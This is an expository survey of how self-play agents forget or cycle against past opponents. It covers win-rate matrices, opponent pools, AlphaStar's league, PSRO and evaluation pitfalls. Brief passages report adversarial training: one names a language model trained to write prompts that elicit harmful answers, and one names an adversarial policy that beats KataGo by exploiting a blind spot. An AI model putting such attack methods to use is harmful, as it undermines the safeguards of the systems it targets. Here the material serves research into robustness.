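No study appears to have run the fresh-network test on a co-learning agent's own past opponents, though some have run similar tests. In the Hanabi experiment of Nekoei and colleagues, joint training prevented forgetting even though the partners' conventions differed so much that the partners scored poorly with one another. This suggests that overwriting was the cause of forgetting, but the partners were frozen, the game was cooperative, and zero forgetting does not guarantee a high score with every partner.

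*BRExIt* (2022) describes a Connect Four agent that trained against all its past selves. Among its checkpoints after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 games, later ones beat earlier ones. However, the agent did not start with a fresh network, and three checkpoints can form a perfect order even in the disc game. *BRExIt* also warns that such an agent may have learned to exploit weaknesses specific to its past selves.

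In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) did something similar to naming the opponent by giving a single network a description of the opponents it should counter. In rock-paper-scissors, ordinary self-play cycled as expected, but this network could play pure rock, pure paper or pure scissors as required, so a lack of network capacity did not cause the cycling.

A recent case from engineering looks more like overwriting. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compares ways of training wind-farm controllers against adversaries that introduce sensor errors. After the eighth round, controllers trained with one method forgot how to run a farm with no adversary, while those trained with self-play still knew how. But the first method had performed best in nearly every round, so there may be a trade-off between handling an adversary and running a farm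 without one.

Rock-paper-scissors already provides one result for the table-based test, since its policy is just three numbers. For larger games, the closest evidence is a simulation by Czarnecki and colleagues in which the learner had no weights. The learner kept a group of strategies from their nine sets of agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled in every game, while groups above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost all of them. Cycling therefore does not require shared weights, even in games with a large element of skill. However, the learner always chose the weakest strategy that qualified, which kept its progress slow enough for cycles to show.

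Kuhn poker, a three-card game that Qin and colleagues used in their experiments, would suit both tests. It has only twelve situations in which a player must decide, so a table-based agent and a network could easily train side by side against the same opponents.

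## Measuring whether an agent still beats its earlier opponents

A win-rate matrix records how an agent at each stage of training performs against its versions from every other stage. The experimenter saves checkpoints at regular intervals and, after training, has each pair play a fixed number of games. The entry in row i, column j is the percentage of those games that checkpoint i won against checkpoint j. When both players have the same role, the entry in row j, column i is 100 minus this one, so only half the table is needed.

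The three matrices below are invented. In the first, the agent improves steadily, and each checkpoint beats the previous one in 60% of games.

| Steady progress | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 2 | 60 | | | | |
| Checkpoint 3 | 69 | 60 | | | |
| Checkpoint 4 | 77 | 69 | 60 | | |
| Checkpoint 5 | 83 | 77 | 69 | 60 | |
| Checkpoint 6 | 88 | 83 | 77 | 69 | 60 |

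In the second, the agent circles as in the disc game and completes a lap every four checkpoints.

| Cycling | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 2 | 73 | | | | |
| Checkpoint 3 | 50 | 73 | | | |
| Checkpoint 4 | 27 | 50 | 73 | | |
| Checkpoint 5 | 50 | 27 | 50 | 73 | |
| Checkpoint 6 | 73 | 50 | 27 | 50 | 73 |

In the third, the agent trains only against the later half of its own history.

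| Limited memory | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 2 | 75 | | | | |
| Checkpoint 3 | 35 | 75 | | | |
| Checkpoint 4 | 35 | 70 | 75 | | |
| Checkpoint 5 | 40 | 35 | 70 | 75 | |
| Checkpoint 6 | 45 | 35 | 65 | 70 | 75 |

Each row shows how one checkpoint does against all its predecessors, and each column shows how successive checkpoints do against the same opponent, so forgetting appears as falling values down a column. In the cycling matrix, the first column drops from 73 to 27 by checkpoint 4, a forgetting score of 0.46, and then recovers. In the limited-memory matrix, the second column drops from 70 to 35 at checkpoint 5, the first checkpoint trained without checkpoint 2 among its opponents.

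Cycling and limited memory both produce losses away from the diagonal. In the cycling matrix, the losses stay at a fixed distance from the diagonal because an agent always loses to its version from three checkpoints earlier. In the limited-memory matrix, the edge of the losses moves away from the diagonal during training because half of a longer history covers more checkpoints.

### Pursuers, evaders and tartan patterns

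The idea of testing agents against their earlier opponents comes from research on coevolution. Cliff and Miller were evolving neural networks to control simulated pursuers and evaders. A pursuer's success against evaders of its own generation could not show whether pursuers were improving, because the evaders were changing too. In 1995 they proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from that generation and every earlier one. They shaded one cell of a grid for each result and called the picture a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". They expected steady progress to appear as a smooth gradation and cycling as diagonal bands.

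Nolfi and Floreano also tested each champion against opponents from later generations, which completes a square table of results for every pairing of generations. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon search such a table for cases where an individual fails to beat an opponent that its ancestor could beat. Some of these losses are brief and others are permanent.

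Real plots are seldom as tidy as Cliff and Miller's sketches. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 plots in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed almost no change, and ten were a patchwork of irregular blocks and lines, like tartan. Some researchers had taken tartan as evidence of cycling, but none of the plots had the regular bands that cycling would produce.

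To find out what tartan means, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations under three conditions:

- Each player was a set of three probabilities, which mutations changed gradually. The populations cycled with a period of about 40 generations, and the plot showed diagonal bands, especially after image processing.
- Each player was a small program that chose its next move from the opponent's last one, so a single mutation could change its behaviour completely. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot was tartan.
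- The players were the same kind of program but reproduced at random, whether they won or lost. The populations drifted without cycling, and the plot was again tartan.

Cartlidge and Bullock could tell irregular cycling from drift only by looking at the moves themselves. When the populations were cycling, a period of rock in one was always followed by a period of paper in the other. Under drift, the two changed independently. A patchy win-rate matrix is therefore good evidence against steady progress but weak evidence for a cycle.

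### A hundred checkpoints of repeated rock-paper-scissors

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) uses these matrices to compare ways of choosing opponents in self-play. The game consists of ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the player with the higher total wins. Each agent sees the last three rounds, so it can learn to exploit patterns in its opponent's play, which adds a little skill to a mostly cyclic game. The researchers trained a neural network for 12,800 games under each method and saved a checkpoint after each of the 100 policy updates. Each cell of a matrix is based on 30 games.

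When the agent trained only against its latest version, it cycled. Each checkpoint beat those just before it, but wins and losses alternated against older ones. When it trained against the later half of its history, it tended to beat the checkpoints inside this window but lost to those just outside it. When it trained against opponents sampled evenly from its whole history, it improved almost steadily, with each checkpoint beating most of its predecessors.

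Another method also sampled from the whole history, but it weighted a checkpoint k places back in proportion to 1/k², so about 61% of games went to the newest stored checkpoint and 94% to the newest ten. The agent almost never played any given older opponent, so storing them did little good, and the method cycled much like latest-opponent training.

The journal version of the paper (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2022) added Connect Four, with 60 checkpoints per method. The table also includes policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that trains each new policy against an equilibrium mixture of the stored ones.

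| Opponents in training | Repeated rock-paper-scissors | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | Cycles | Slow progress, winning 53% on average against older checkpoints |
| Whole history, mostly recent | Cycles | Much like latest version |
| Later half of history | Loses just outside the window | Loses just outside the window |
| Whole history, evenly | Beats most older checkpoints | Beats most older checkpoints |
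| PSRO | Checkpoints after the 37th lose to the 20th–26th | Progress, with lower win rates than whole history |

Hernandez and colleagues attribute the losses outside the window to the lack of a guarantee that Zhou and colleagues described, which begins as soon as a checkpoint leaves the pool. They were surprised to find the effect in Connect Four, where general skill matters much more. They suggest that either cycles in the game or the neural network causes it. The first explanation corresponds to strategic conflict and the second to overwriting, and a win-rate matrix cannot distinguish between them.

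### Precision and cost

If two checkpoints are equally strong, the standard error of a win rate from 30 games is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 0.091. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, roughly 18 percentage points, so an agent with a measured win rate of 60% could have a true win rate below 50%.

A hundred checkpoints form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, which at 30 games each makes 148,500 games, nearly twelve times as many as in the training run. Even if all the checkpoints were equally strong, one side would win at least 70% of its games in about 210 of the pairs by chance. A single odd cell is therefore weak evidence. A band of odd cells is much better evidence, since ten cells contain 300 games and have a combined margin of error of under 6 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points in every cell would take 385 games per pair, or 1.9 million in total.

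Testing fewer checkpoints takes less computation. Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures for 500 generations to compete for a cube, and tested only about every tenth champion. This cut the computation a hundredfold, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of champions. They argue that skipping champions loses mostly short-term detail and makes long-term trends easier to see. With ten checkpoints instead of a hundred, the same 148,500 games would allow 3,300 per pair, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points.

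Testing only some checkpoints can hide a cycle if the gap between them matches its period. In Cartlidge and Bullock's first condition, testing every 40th generation would catch each population at about the same point in its cycle, so nearly every cell would show much the same result. Testing a few closely spaced checkpoints as well would expose the cycle.

Playing more test games does not measure how much results vary between training runs. Hernandez and colleagues published matrices from single runs because repeating the runs would have taken too many resources. They describe the behaviour as representative of many runs but give no figures for the variation.

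### Numbers that hide a lost opponent

The win rate against the current opponent is the easiest figure to collect but the least informative. In Singh's paint game, this rate stayed near 50% while the agent got worse.

An Elo rating can even rise while the agent cycles through the same strategies. In the cycling matrix above, each checkpoint beats the one before it 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gain of about 174 Elo points. Ratings based only on games between neighbouring checkpoints would put checkpoint 5 about 695 points above checkpoint 1, which implies that it should win 98% of their games. It actually wins 50%, because the agent has returned to the strategy it used at checkpoint 1.

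Testing against all the earlier checkpoints avoids this error, but an average can still hide an opponent the agent no longer beats. Suppose an agent wins 60% of its games against each of ten equally rated opponents. After more training, it wins 75% against nine of them and 20% against the tenth. Its average rises to 69.5%, and its Elo rating rises from 70 to 143 points above theirs, even though it now loses four games in five to an opponent it used to beat.

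The minimum win rate would reveal this loss, but the lowest of many noisy results tends to be too low. If an agent had a true win rate of 60% against each of 99 opponents and played 30 games against each, its lowest measured win rate would typically be about 37%. The experimenter should therefore run new games for the worst few match-ups before concluding that the agent has forgotten anything.

Neither the average nor the minimum covers opponents outside the test set. Exploitability does, by asking how much a best response to the agent could win:

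exploitability of p = the largest V(q, p) over all possible policies q

This form applies to symmetric zero-sum games, where an equilibrium policy scores zero. In terms of win rates, the score is the best response's win rate minus 50%. The next table compares the measures for three rock-paper-scissors policies. The test set contains nine opponents that always play rock and one that always plays scissors, and a tie counts as half a win.

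| Agent's policy | Average win rate | Minimum win rate | Best response's win rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 90% | 0% | 100% | 50 points |
| Half rock, half paper | 72.5% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Each action equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The policy that always plays paper has the highest average score, even though it loses every game to scissors. The other two policies have the same minimum score, although an opponent that always plays paper would win 75% of its games against the half-and-half policy. The minimum doesn't reflect this weakness because no opponent in the test set plays paper. Zhou and colleagues distinguish two goals, the best average payoff and the best guaranteed payoff. The average score suits the first, provided the test set has the same proportions as the expected opponents, and exploitability suits the second.

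In large games, nobody can compute an exact best response, so experimenters freeze the agent and train a new opponent against it. If the new opponent wins 70% of its games, the agent's exploitability is at least 20 points. If the new opponent fails to beat the agent, the agent may be hard to exploit, or the training may have been too short. Exploitability does not measure forgetting directly, since the agent may never have learned to defend against the strategy that beats it. To show that the agent lost a skill, the experimenter needs its earlier results against the same opponent, which are in the columns of the matrix.

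Hernandez and colleagues also summarize the matrix by treating it as a game in which each player chooses a checkpoint. If the agent improves steadily, the equilibrium of this game puts all its weight on the newest checkpoint. Weight on an old checkpoint suggests that later ones have not fully replaced it. In Connect Four, checkpoints 12 to 19 held 27% of the weight after the agent trained against opponents from the later half of its history. The weights of individual checkpoints are unstable, though. In the PSRO run on rock-paper-scissors, the 92nd checkpoint had the largest weight, about 3%, when the game included only the first 92 checkpoints, but its weight fell to about 1% when the last eight were added.

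### Opponents from outside the run

A checkpoint matrix in which an agent beats every opponent can still overstate its strength if all the opponents come from its own training run. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, against current competitors, historical progress, against earlier ones, and global progress, against new ones. A checkpoint matrix measures historical progress.

Historical and global progress diverged in the Connect Four run from *BRExIt*. Later checkpoints beat earlier ones, but the earliest of the three was the hardest for a planning program to beat. The program plans by simulating possible continuations, and the researchers measured how many simulations it needed to win 80% of the time. It needed 95 against the earliest checkpoint, which was the weakest of the three in the matrix, and 79 against each of the other two. The researchers suspect that the earliest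 checkpoint's highly random play disrupted the planner's shallow searches.

Nolfi and Floreano had found something similar with predators and prey. Individuals that evolved against past champions as well as the current one were better at beating their own ancestors. But Miconi and Channon report that, in some conditions, these individuals lost to ones that had evolved only against current opponents.

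For the same reason, a tidier matrix does not prove that one training method is better than another. Hernandez and colleagues compared methods directly by having their checkpoints play one another, with each side using its best mixture. In Connect Four, PSRO beat every other method by about 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to winning 57.5% of games, even though whole-history training had the more impressive matrix. In rock-paper-scissors, latest-opponent training did better than whole-history training, even though its agents cycled. Its checkpoints soon included players favouring each of rock, paper and scissors, and a mixture of those is hard to beat even if each player alone is easy to exploit.

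Human-written opponents provide a more independent test. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing programs and improve them using replays, while the models' weights stayed fixed. The opponents were 1,920 programs people wrote for 12 games in an annual programming competition. Because these opponents and their ratings never change, scores from different revisions of a model's program are directly comparable.

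Later revisions were often worse than earlier ones. In Dorado, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes, the model GLM-5.3 raised its program from rank 41 to rank 2, but two of its other attempts fell to ranks 46 and 43. The model went back to its best version before trying again. The benchmark's final score is that of the best revision, so it can never show a decline.

The opponents here do not learn, so this is not co-learning. The losses come from edits to a program rather than changes to a network's weights. The same kind of table would still work, with a row for each revision and a column for each human-written program. Yang and colleagues' full tests return a result for every opponent, so comparing those results across revisions would show which opponents a revision had stopped beating.

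## Training against stored past opponents

The obvious remedy for the missing guarantee is to keep old opponents and continue playing them. In the best-known early version, *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew evolved players of Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses, and saved the best player of each generation in a "hall of fame". New players faced a sample from the hall as well as some of their current rivals, and the results against both decided which of them reproduced.

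Agents that learn by gradient updates can use much the same procedure:

1. At fixed intervals, or whenever the agent passes some test, the training program adds a frozen copy of its policy to an opponent pool.
2. Before each game, a sampling rule picks either the newest opponent or a stored one.
3. The agent updates its weights after the game. The stored copy stays as it is.
4. Some methods keep every copy for good. Others drop the oldest, or give them so little weight that they hardly ever play.

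If the newest opponent qₜ gets a share w₀ of the games and each stored opponent qᵢ gets a share wᵢ, the average update becomes

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + α (w₀ ∇V(pₜ, qₜ) + Σᵢ wᵢ ∇V(pₜ, qᵢ))

The formula now includes the payoffs against old opponents. When training against the newest opponent starts to lower the payoff against qᵢ, the term for qᵢ counteracts the drop with weight wᵢ. The other terms can still outweigh it, so the result depends heavily on how the sampling rule sets the shares.

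### The bias of even sampling

The simplest rule gives every stored policy the same chance. Suppose that each episode consists of one game and adds one policy to the pool. At episode k the pool holds k policies, so each has a chance of 1/k. By episode n, the expected number of games against policy e is

1/e + 1/(e + 1) + … + 1/n ≈ ln(n/e)

After 500 episodes, the agent has played policy 5 about 4.6 times on average and policy 250 only 0.7 times. A third of all games have been against the oldest tenth of the policies, and 15% have been against the newest half. Saving a policy only every hundred games would multiply the counts by a hundred but leave these proportions unchanged.

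Drawing opponents only from the later half of the history removes most of this bias. When the history holds k policies, each policy in that half has a 2/k chance of being drawn. A policy leaves that half once the history has doubled in length since the policy joined, so it plays about 2 ln 2, or 1.4, games in total, whether it joined early or late.

| Policy | Expected games by episode 500, whole history | Expected games by episode 500, later half | Chance of a game at episode 500, whole history | Chance of a game at episode 500, later half |
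|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 250 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 450 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

For retention, the last two columns matter more than the first two, because a skill the agent practised early can fade later. The later-half rule evens out the totals by dropping old opponents entirely, and the win-rate matrices of Hernandez and colleagues show that the agent starts losing to those opponents once they are dropped. A compromise is to make each policy's chance of being drawn proportional to its number. Policy 5 then gets about 2.0 games by episode 500 and policy 250 gets 1.0, but the chance of drawing policy 5 has by then fallen to one in 25,000.

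Sampling evenly from all saved policies never excludes an old one, but the gaps between meetings grow with the pool. If the agent plays one game per episode, the probability that it does not meet a particular old policy between episodes k and m is k/m. For example, it has a 50% chance of not meeting policy 5 between episodes 500 and 1,000. Playing many games for each saved policy makes such long gaps much rarer.

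### Simulated sumo

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated robots to knock each other over or push each other out of a ring, and varied how much of the opponent's history they sampled from. They drew each training opponent at random, with equal probability, from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the newest version. With δ = 1, a robot trained only against the latest version, with δ = 0.5 against the later half of the history, and with δ = 0 against all of it.

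They trained one agent with each of four values of δ and had the four play one another. To even out fluctuations in training, they averaged the results over 30 checkpoints, taken every 100 iterations after the first 3,000. They played 800 games for each win rate. The win and loss rates below don't add up to one because some games were draws.

| Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
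|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version (δ = 1) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Latest fifth of history (δ = 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Later half (δ = 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The best window depended on the robot's body. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because of how the robots behave before training. An untrained four-legged ant is a decent opponent in a small ring, but an untrained humanoid can't stand up and loses within a few steps. By the calculation above, the humanoid that trained against its whole history played about a third of its games against versions from the first tenth of training, many of which presumably still fell over.

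These figures measure strength but not retention, because each agent played rivals from the other three training runs and never its own past versions. The later-half humanoid may have forgotten as much as the matrices of Hernandez and colleagues suggest and still have won.

Old opponents also helped in a way unrelated to memory. In a race between two ants, training against the most recent opponent let one side pull ahead early, and the other never recovered. Random old versions gave the weaker side opponents it could learn from.

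### Choosing opponents by their results

A rule that looks at results can spend fewer games on opponents the agent always beats. OpenAI's Dota 2 system played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, it added a copy of itself to the pool every ten iterations and gave each stored opponent i a quality score qᵢ. It drew opponents with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). A new copy started with the highest score in the pool, and whenever the agent beat a stored opponent, that opponent's score changed by

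qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

where N is the number of stored opponents and η is 0.01. If the agent lost, the score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for the fact that some opponents play less often than others. On average, an opponent's score falls by ηx/N per game against the pool, where x is the agent's win rate against it, however seldom it is drawn.

OpenAI also used the distribution of opponents to gauge progress. While the agent was improving fast, old versions soon had very low scores. Later in training, the agent kept facing a much wider range of past versions, which OpenAI took as a sign that progress had slowed.

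This rule responds slowly to forgetting because a score can never rise. Suppose an old opponent's score is 5 points below the highest scores, so the agent plays it 148 times less often than each top-scoring opponent. If the agent then forgets how to beat it, the old opponent's score stops falling, but it regains its share of games only as the other scores fall. If the agent wins half its games against the top-scoring opponents, closing the gap takes about 1,000 games per stored opponent. For a pool that stayed at 100 opponents, that would be 100,000 games against the pool, or 500,000 games in all if 20% of games are against the pool. OpenAI's appendix on self-play reports no run without past opponents, so it doesn't show how much forgetting the scheme prevented.

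AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, used a rule that depends directly on the agent's current win rate x against each stored opponent. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call it prioritised fictitious self-play, after the older method of playing against all previous policies evenly. The chance of drawing opponent B from the set of candidates C is

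f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly so for larger p. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the agent's own level. It suits a struggling agent that would learn little from losing every game. With three stored opponents and p = 2, the shares come out as follows:

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Even sampling | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
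|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

If the agent forgets how to beat an old opponent, that opponent's weight goes up as soon as the agent's estimated win rate against it falls. But both weightings are zero for an opponent that the agent always beats, so the agent stops playing it in training, and the training games can't show whether the agent has started losing to it. AlphaStar avoided this problem by running separate evaluation games throughout training to keep its win-rate estimates up to date.

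### The AlphaStar league

Vinyals and colleagues applied this rule to a whole league of agents. Three main agents, one for each of StarCraft's three races, played 35% of their games as ordinary self-play and 50% against prioritised past players of every kind. They played the remaining 15% against past main agents they could no longer beat and against exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses. If there were no such opponents, these games were also self-play.

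The league had two kinds of exploiter:

- Three main exploiters trained mostly against the current main agents. Each joined the league as a frozen player once it beat all three of them in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and then started again from a policy that imitates human players.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They joined on similar terms, with the 70% threshold applied to all the players in the league, and had a one-in-four chance of starting again each time.

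Only the learning exploiters started again. Their frozen copies stayed, and in 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested retention directly, which few large projects have done. In a reduced set-up with one map, one race and no exploiters, they compared four ways of choosing opponents. For each, they recorded the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, and its Elo rating against a separate set of test agents.

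| Training opponents | Lowest win rate against past versions | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 46% | 1,519 |
| All past versions, evenly | 69% | 1,143 |
| All past versions, prioritised | 70% | 1,273 |
| Half latest version, half prioritised past versions | 71% | 1,540 |

Each of the three pools raised the lowest win rate by at least 23 percentage points. Sampling opponents evenly also lowered the agent's rating by 376 Elo points, which on the scale of Vinyals and colleagues means losing about 83% of games. Prioritised sampling recovered some of the lost strength, and the mixed rule, with half the games played against the latest version, left no measurable loss.

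The forgetting was also fairly mild. Even with latest-opponent training, the agent's worst result against its past versions was, on average, just short of an even score. One possible reason is that all the agents started from a policy that imitates humans and were penalized for moving away from it, which may have preserved old skills under every rule. The comparison also includes no estimate of how much results would vary between repeated training runs.

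In the full league, the main agents rarely formed cycles with one another. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among all the league's players, in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. Around 200 cycles were made up only of main agents, while about three million included at least one exploiter, so such cycles are clearly possible in StarCraft.

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies the AlphaStar rule, with p = 2, to teams of simulated drones that chase an evader. The learning side plays half its episodes against its newest opponent and half against the prioritised pool. A team's policy enters its own pool only once its score against the whole opposing pool passes a threshold, so a policy that has lost too many old skills has to keep training. This score rewards quick catches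 more than slow ones and penalises a side for crashing.

Three pursuers trained against a pool of past opponents caught the evader from the latest-opponent run in 93.3% of episodes, while the pursuers trained alongside that evader caught it in only 50.9%. Against the evader trained with a pool, the two teams' catch rates were 88.4% and 22.5%, respectively. The pool-trained pursuers were much stronger, but none of the tests used a team's own earlier opponents, so the weaker team may have learned less without having forgotten anything.

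### Policy-space response oracles

Another way to set the weights is to work out which mixture of stored opponents would be hardest to exploit. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced this method, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In each round, the stored policies first play one another to fill in a table of payoffs. A solver then treats the table as a small game in which each player chooses a stored policy, and finds an equilibrium. Finally, a new policy trains against that equilibrium mixture until it is close to a best response, and joins the pool.

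In rock-paper-scissors, starting from a single policy that always plays rock, the method runs as follows:

| Round | Stored policies | Equilibrium mixture | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None earns more than zero |

After three rounds the mixture is the equilibrium of the full game. With exact best responses and a finite number of pure strategies, the mixture always reaches an equilibrium eventually, because each round either adds a strategy or shows that no strategy can improve on the mixture. In the worst case the pool must include every strategy in the game. A neural network finds only an approximate best response, and in a large game the designer has to stop long before the pool is complete.

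The table also shows why PSRO can appear to forget. In round 2, rock is still in the pool but has no weight in the mixture, so the new policy learns scissors and loses every game to rock. PSRO preserves old skills in the mixture as a whole, but not necessarily in each policy. In the matrices of Hernandez and colleagues, later PSRO checkpoints lost to a group of earlier ones while the mixture of all of them did well in Connect Four. A designer who uses only the newest network gets little of this protection.

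Vinyals and colleagues see their league as a relative of PSRO in which best responses are trained against particular opponents. For example, main agents train against the whole league, while main exploiters train against the main agents.

### Two studies that found no benefit

Training against stored opponents leaves fewer games against current ones, and in a short training run this may do more harm than good. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents for a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Each run lasted 320,000 games. The agents then played 1,000 games against each of three kinds of hand-written opponent. An evenly matched agent would win a quarter of these games.

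| Learning method and training opponents | Wins against random players | Wins against greedy players | Wins against the best hand-written players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Policy gradient, earlier checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Value estimates, current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Value estimates, earlier checkpoints | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |

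Training against the current policy did better in all six comparisons. Patwa attributes this to old checkpoints making mistakes the agent has already learned to punish, so games against them teach it little. With 1,000 test games per figure, the policy-gradient differences are small enough to be chance and most of the differences for value estimates are too large for that, although each figure comes from a single training run.

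The comparison may also be uneven. In current-policy training, the learner plays all four seats and learns from each. If the checkpoints took three of the seats, as the hand-written opponent did in another of Patwa's experiments, the learner collected only about a quarter as much data per game, which could explain the gap on its own.

In *Syllabus*, a paper on a software library for choosing training tasks and opponents, Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) compared latest-opponent training, even sampling and prioritised sampling in a simple game of laser tag. They found no difference between the three. Training lasted 4,000 updates and saved a copy every 800, so the pool never held more than a handful of opponents. The test opponent moved at random, so it was a poor test of strategy. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that training might need to run longer before old opponents become useful.

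Neither study tested agents against their own earlier opponents, so neither shows whether the pool improved retention. Their results are consistent with the AlphaStar comparison, in which sampling opponents evenly also produced a weaker agent. The two studies are evidence against routinely storing opponents, particularly when training is short and the agent will only face opponents like those in the tests.

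### Language models as opponents

Several recent projects have language models compete with one another, but their main results give little evidence about retention. The closest to a hall of fame is *Digital Red Queen* (2026), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues. A language model writes programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer, and each round is a search for a program that defeats all the previous winners. Over many rounds, the programs became better at beating human-written ones that weren't used in the process, which is evidence of general strength. The retention comes from the selection rule, which gives low scores to programs that lose to old winners, and the language model's weights don't change.

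In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model learns two roles at the same time, an attacker that writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and a defender that has to answer safely. The reported gains are on standard safety benchmarks. A fixed benchmark can reveal a general decline, but it can't show whether the defender still resists attacks that the attacker used early in training and then dropped.

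In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) train pools of four to nine language models. Two models answer the same instruction, the others judge the answers, and the models then train on the results. An algorithm learns to pick the instructions that are currently most informative, but every instruction always keeps some chance of being picked. Old opponents have no chance of being picked, because each duel uses the models as they are in the current iteration. Each iteration also starts a new set of comparisons. The main result is an average over 12 benchmarks of reasoning, coding and other skills, on which the method beat the best rival training method by up to 7.4%.

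To test retention in such systems, an experimenter could play saved attackers against saved defenders and record the win rates in a matrix. If an old attacker succeeds more often against the final defender than against the defender from its own stage of training, the defender has lost some of its ability to stop that attacker.

### What a pool guarantees and what it costs

If an agent wins at least 60% of its games against every opponent in its pool, it also wins at least 60% against a mixture that picks one of them at random before each game. This is because the agent's win rate against the mixture is an average of its win rates against the members. The guarantee covers only the stored policies and their mixtures.

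Ordinary training against a pool of past opponents doesn't guarantee that an agent can beat each of them, because it raises a weighted average of the agent's results. With a hundred equally weighted opponents, an agent can win 99% of its games and still lose every game to one of them. Vinyals and colleagues therefore put most weight on the hardest opponents, which moves the goal from the best average toward the best worst case. They argue that an even mixture would let the agent ignore a rare but effective counter-strategy.

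In rock-paper-scissors, every policy scores zero on average against an even pool of rock, paper and scissors, so even an agent that always plays rock has no reason to change. If the hardest opponents are given more weight, an agent that plays too much rock meets paper more often and shifts toward scissors, though it can still go too far and play too much scissors.

Storing past opponents is the least demanding part of this method. An AlphaStar player needs 55 million weights to play, so at four bytes per weight the whole league of 900 takes up about 200 gigabytes. Playing against them takes more resources, because each game against a stored opponent is one fewer against the newest, and a prioritised rule also needs evaluation games to keep its win rates current. AlphaStar used the most computation on exploiters, which made up nine of its twelve learning agents. Each of the twelve used 32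 of Google's specialised processors for 44 days.

### Opponents the pool has never met

Exploiters are added because an agent's past selves are a narrow range of opponents. In their reduced set-up, Vinyals and colleagues found that adding main exploiters to a league of main agents raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and that also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The main agents already remembered how to play well against their past selves, but the exploiters gave them practice against strategies that their own training would not have produced.

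Bansal and colleagues had met the same problem in sumo matches. After very long training, an agent did well against its own opponent but badly against opponents from runs with a different random start. So they trained three policies at once, each of which could face past or present versions of any of the three. In humanoid sumo, the best policy from such a group clearly beat the best of three policies that had each trained alone. For ant agents it made little difference, perhaps because they behave much the same from one run to the next.

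The best-known warning is the Go program KataGo. It learned by self-play to play far better than any human, and its newer versions easily beat its older ones. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of it and trained an adversary solely to beat that copy. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), reports that the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect in time. The adversary is not a strong player in general, and human amateurs can beat it.

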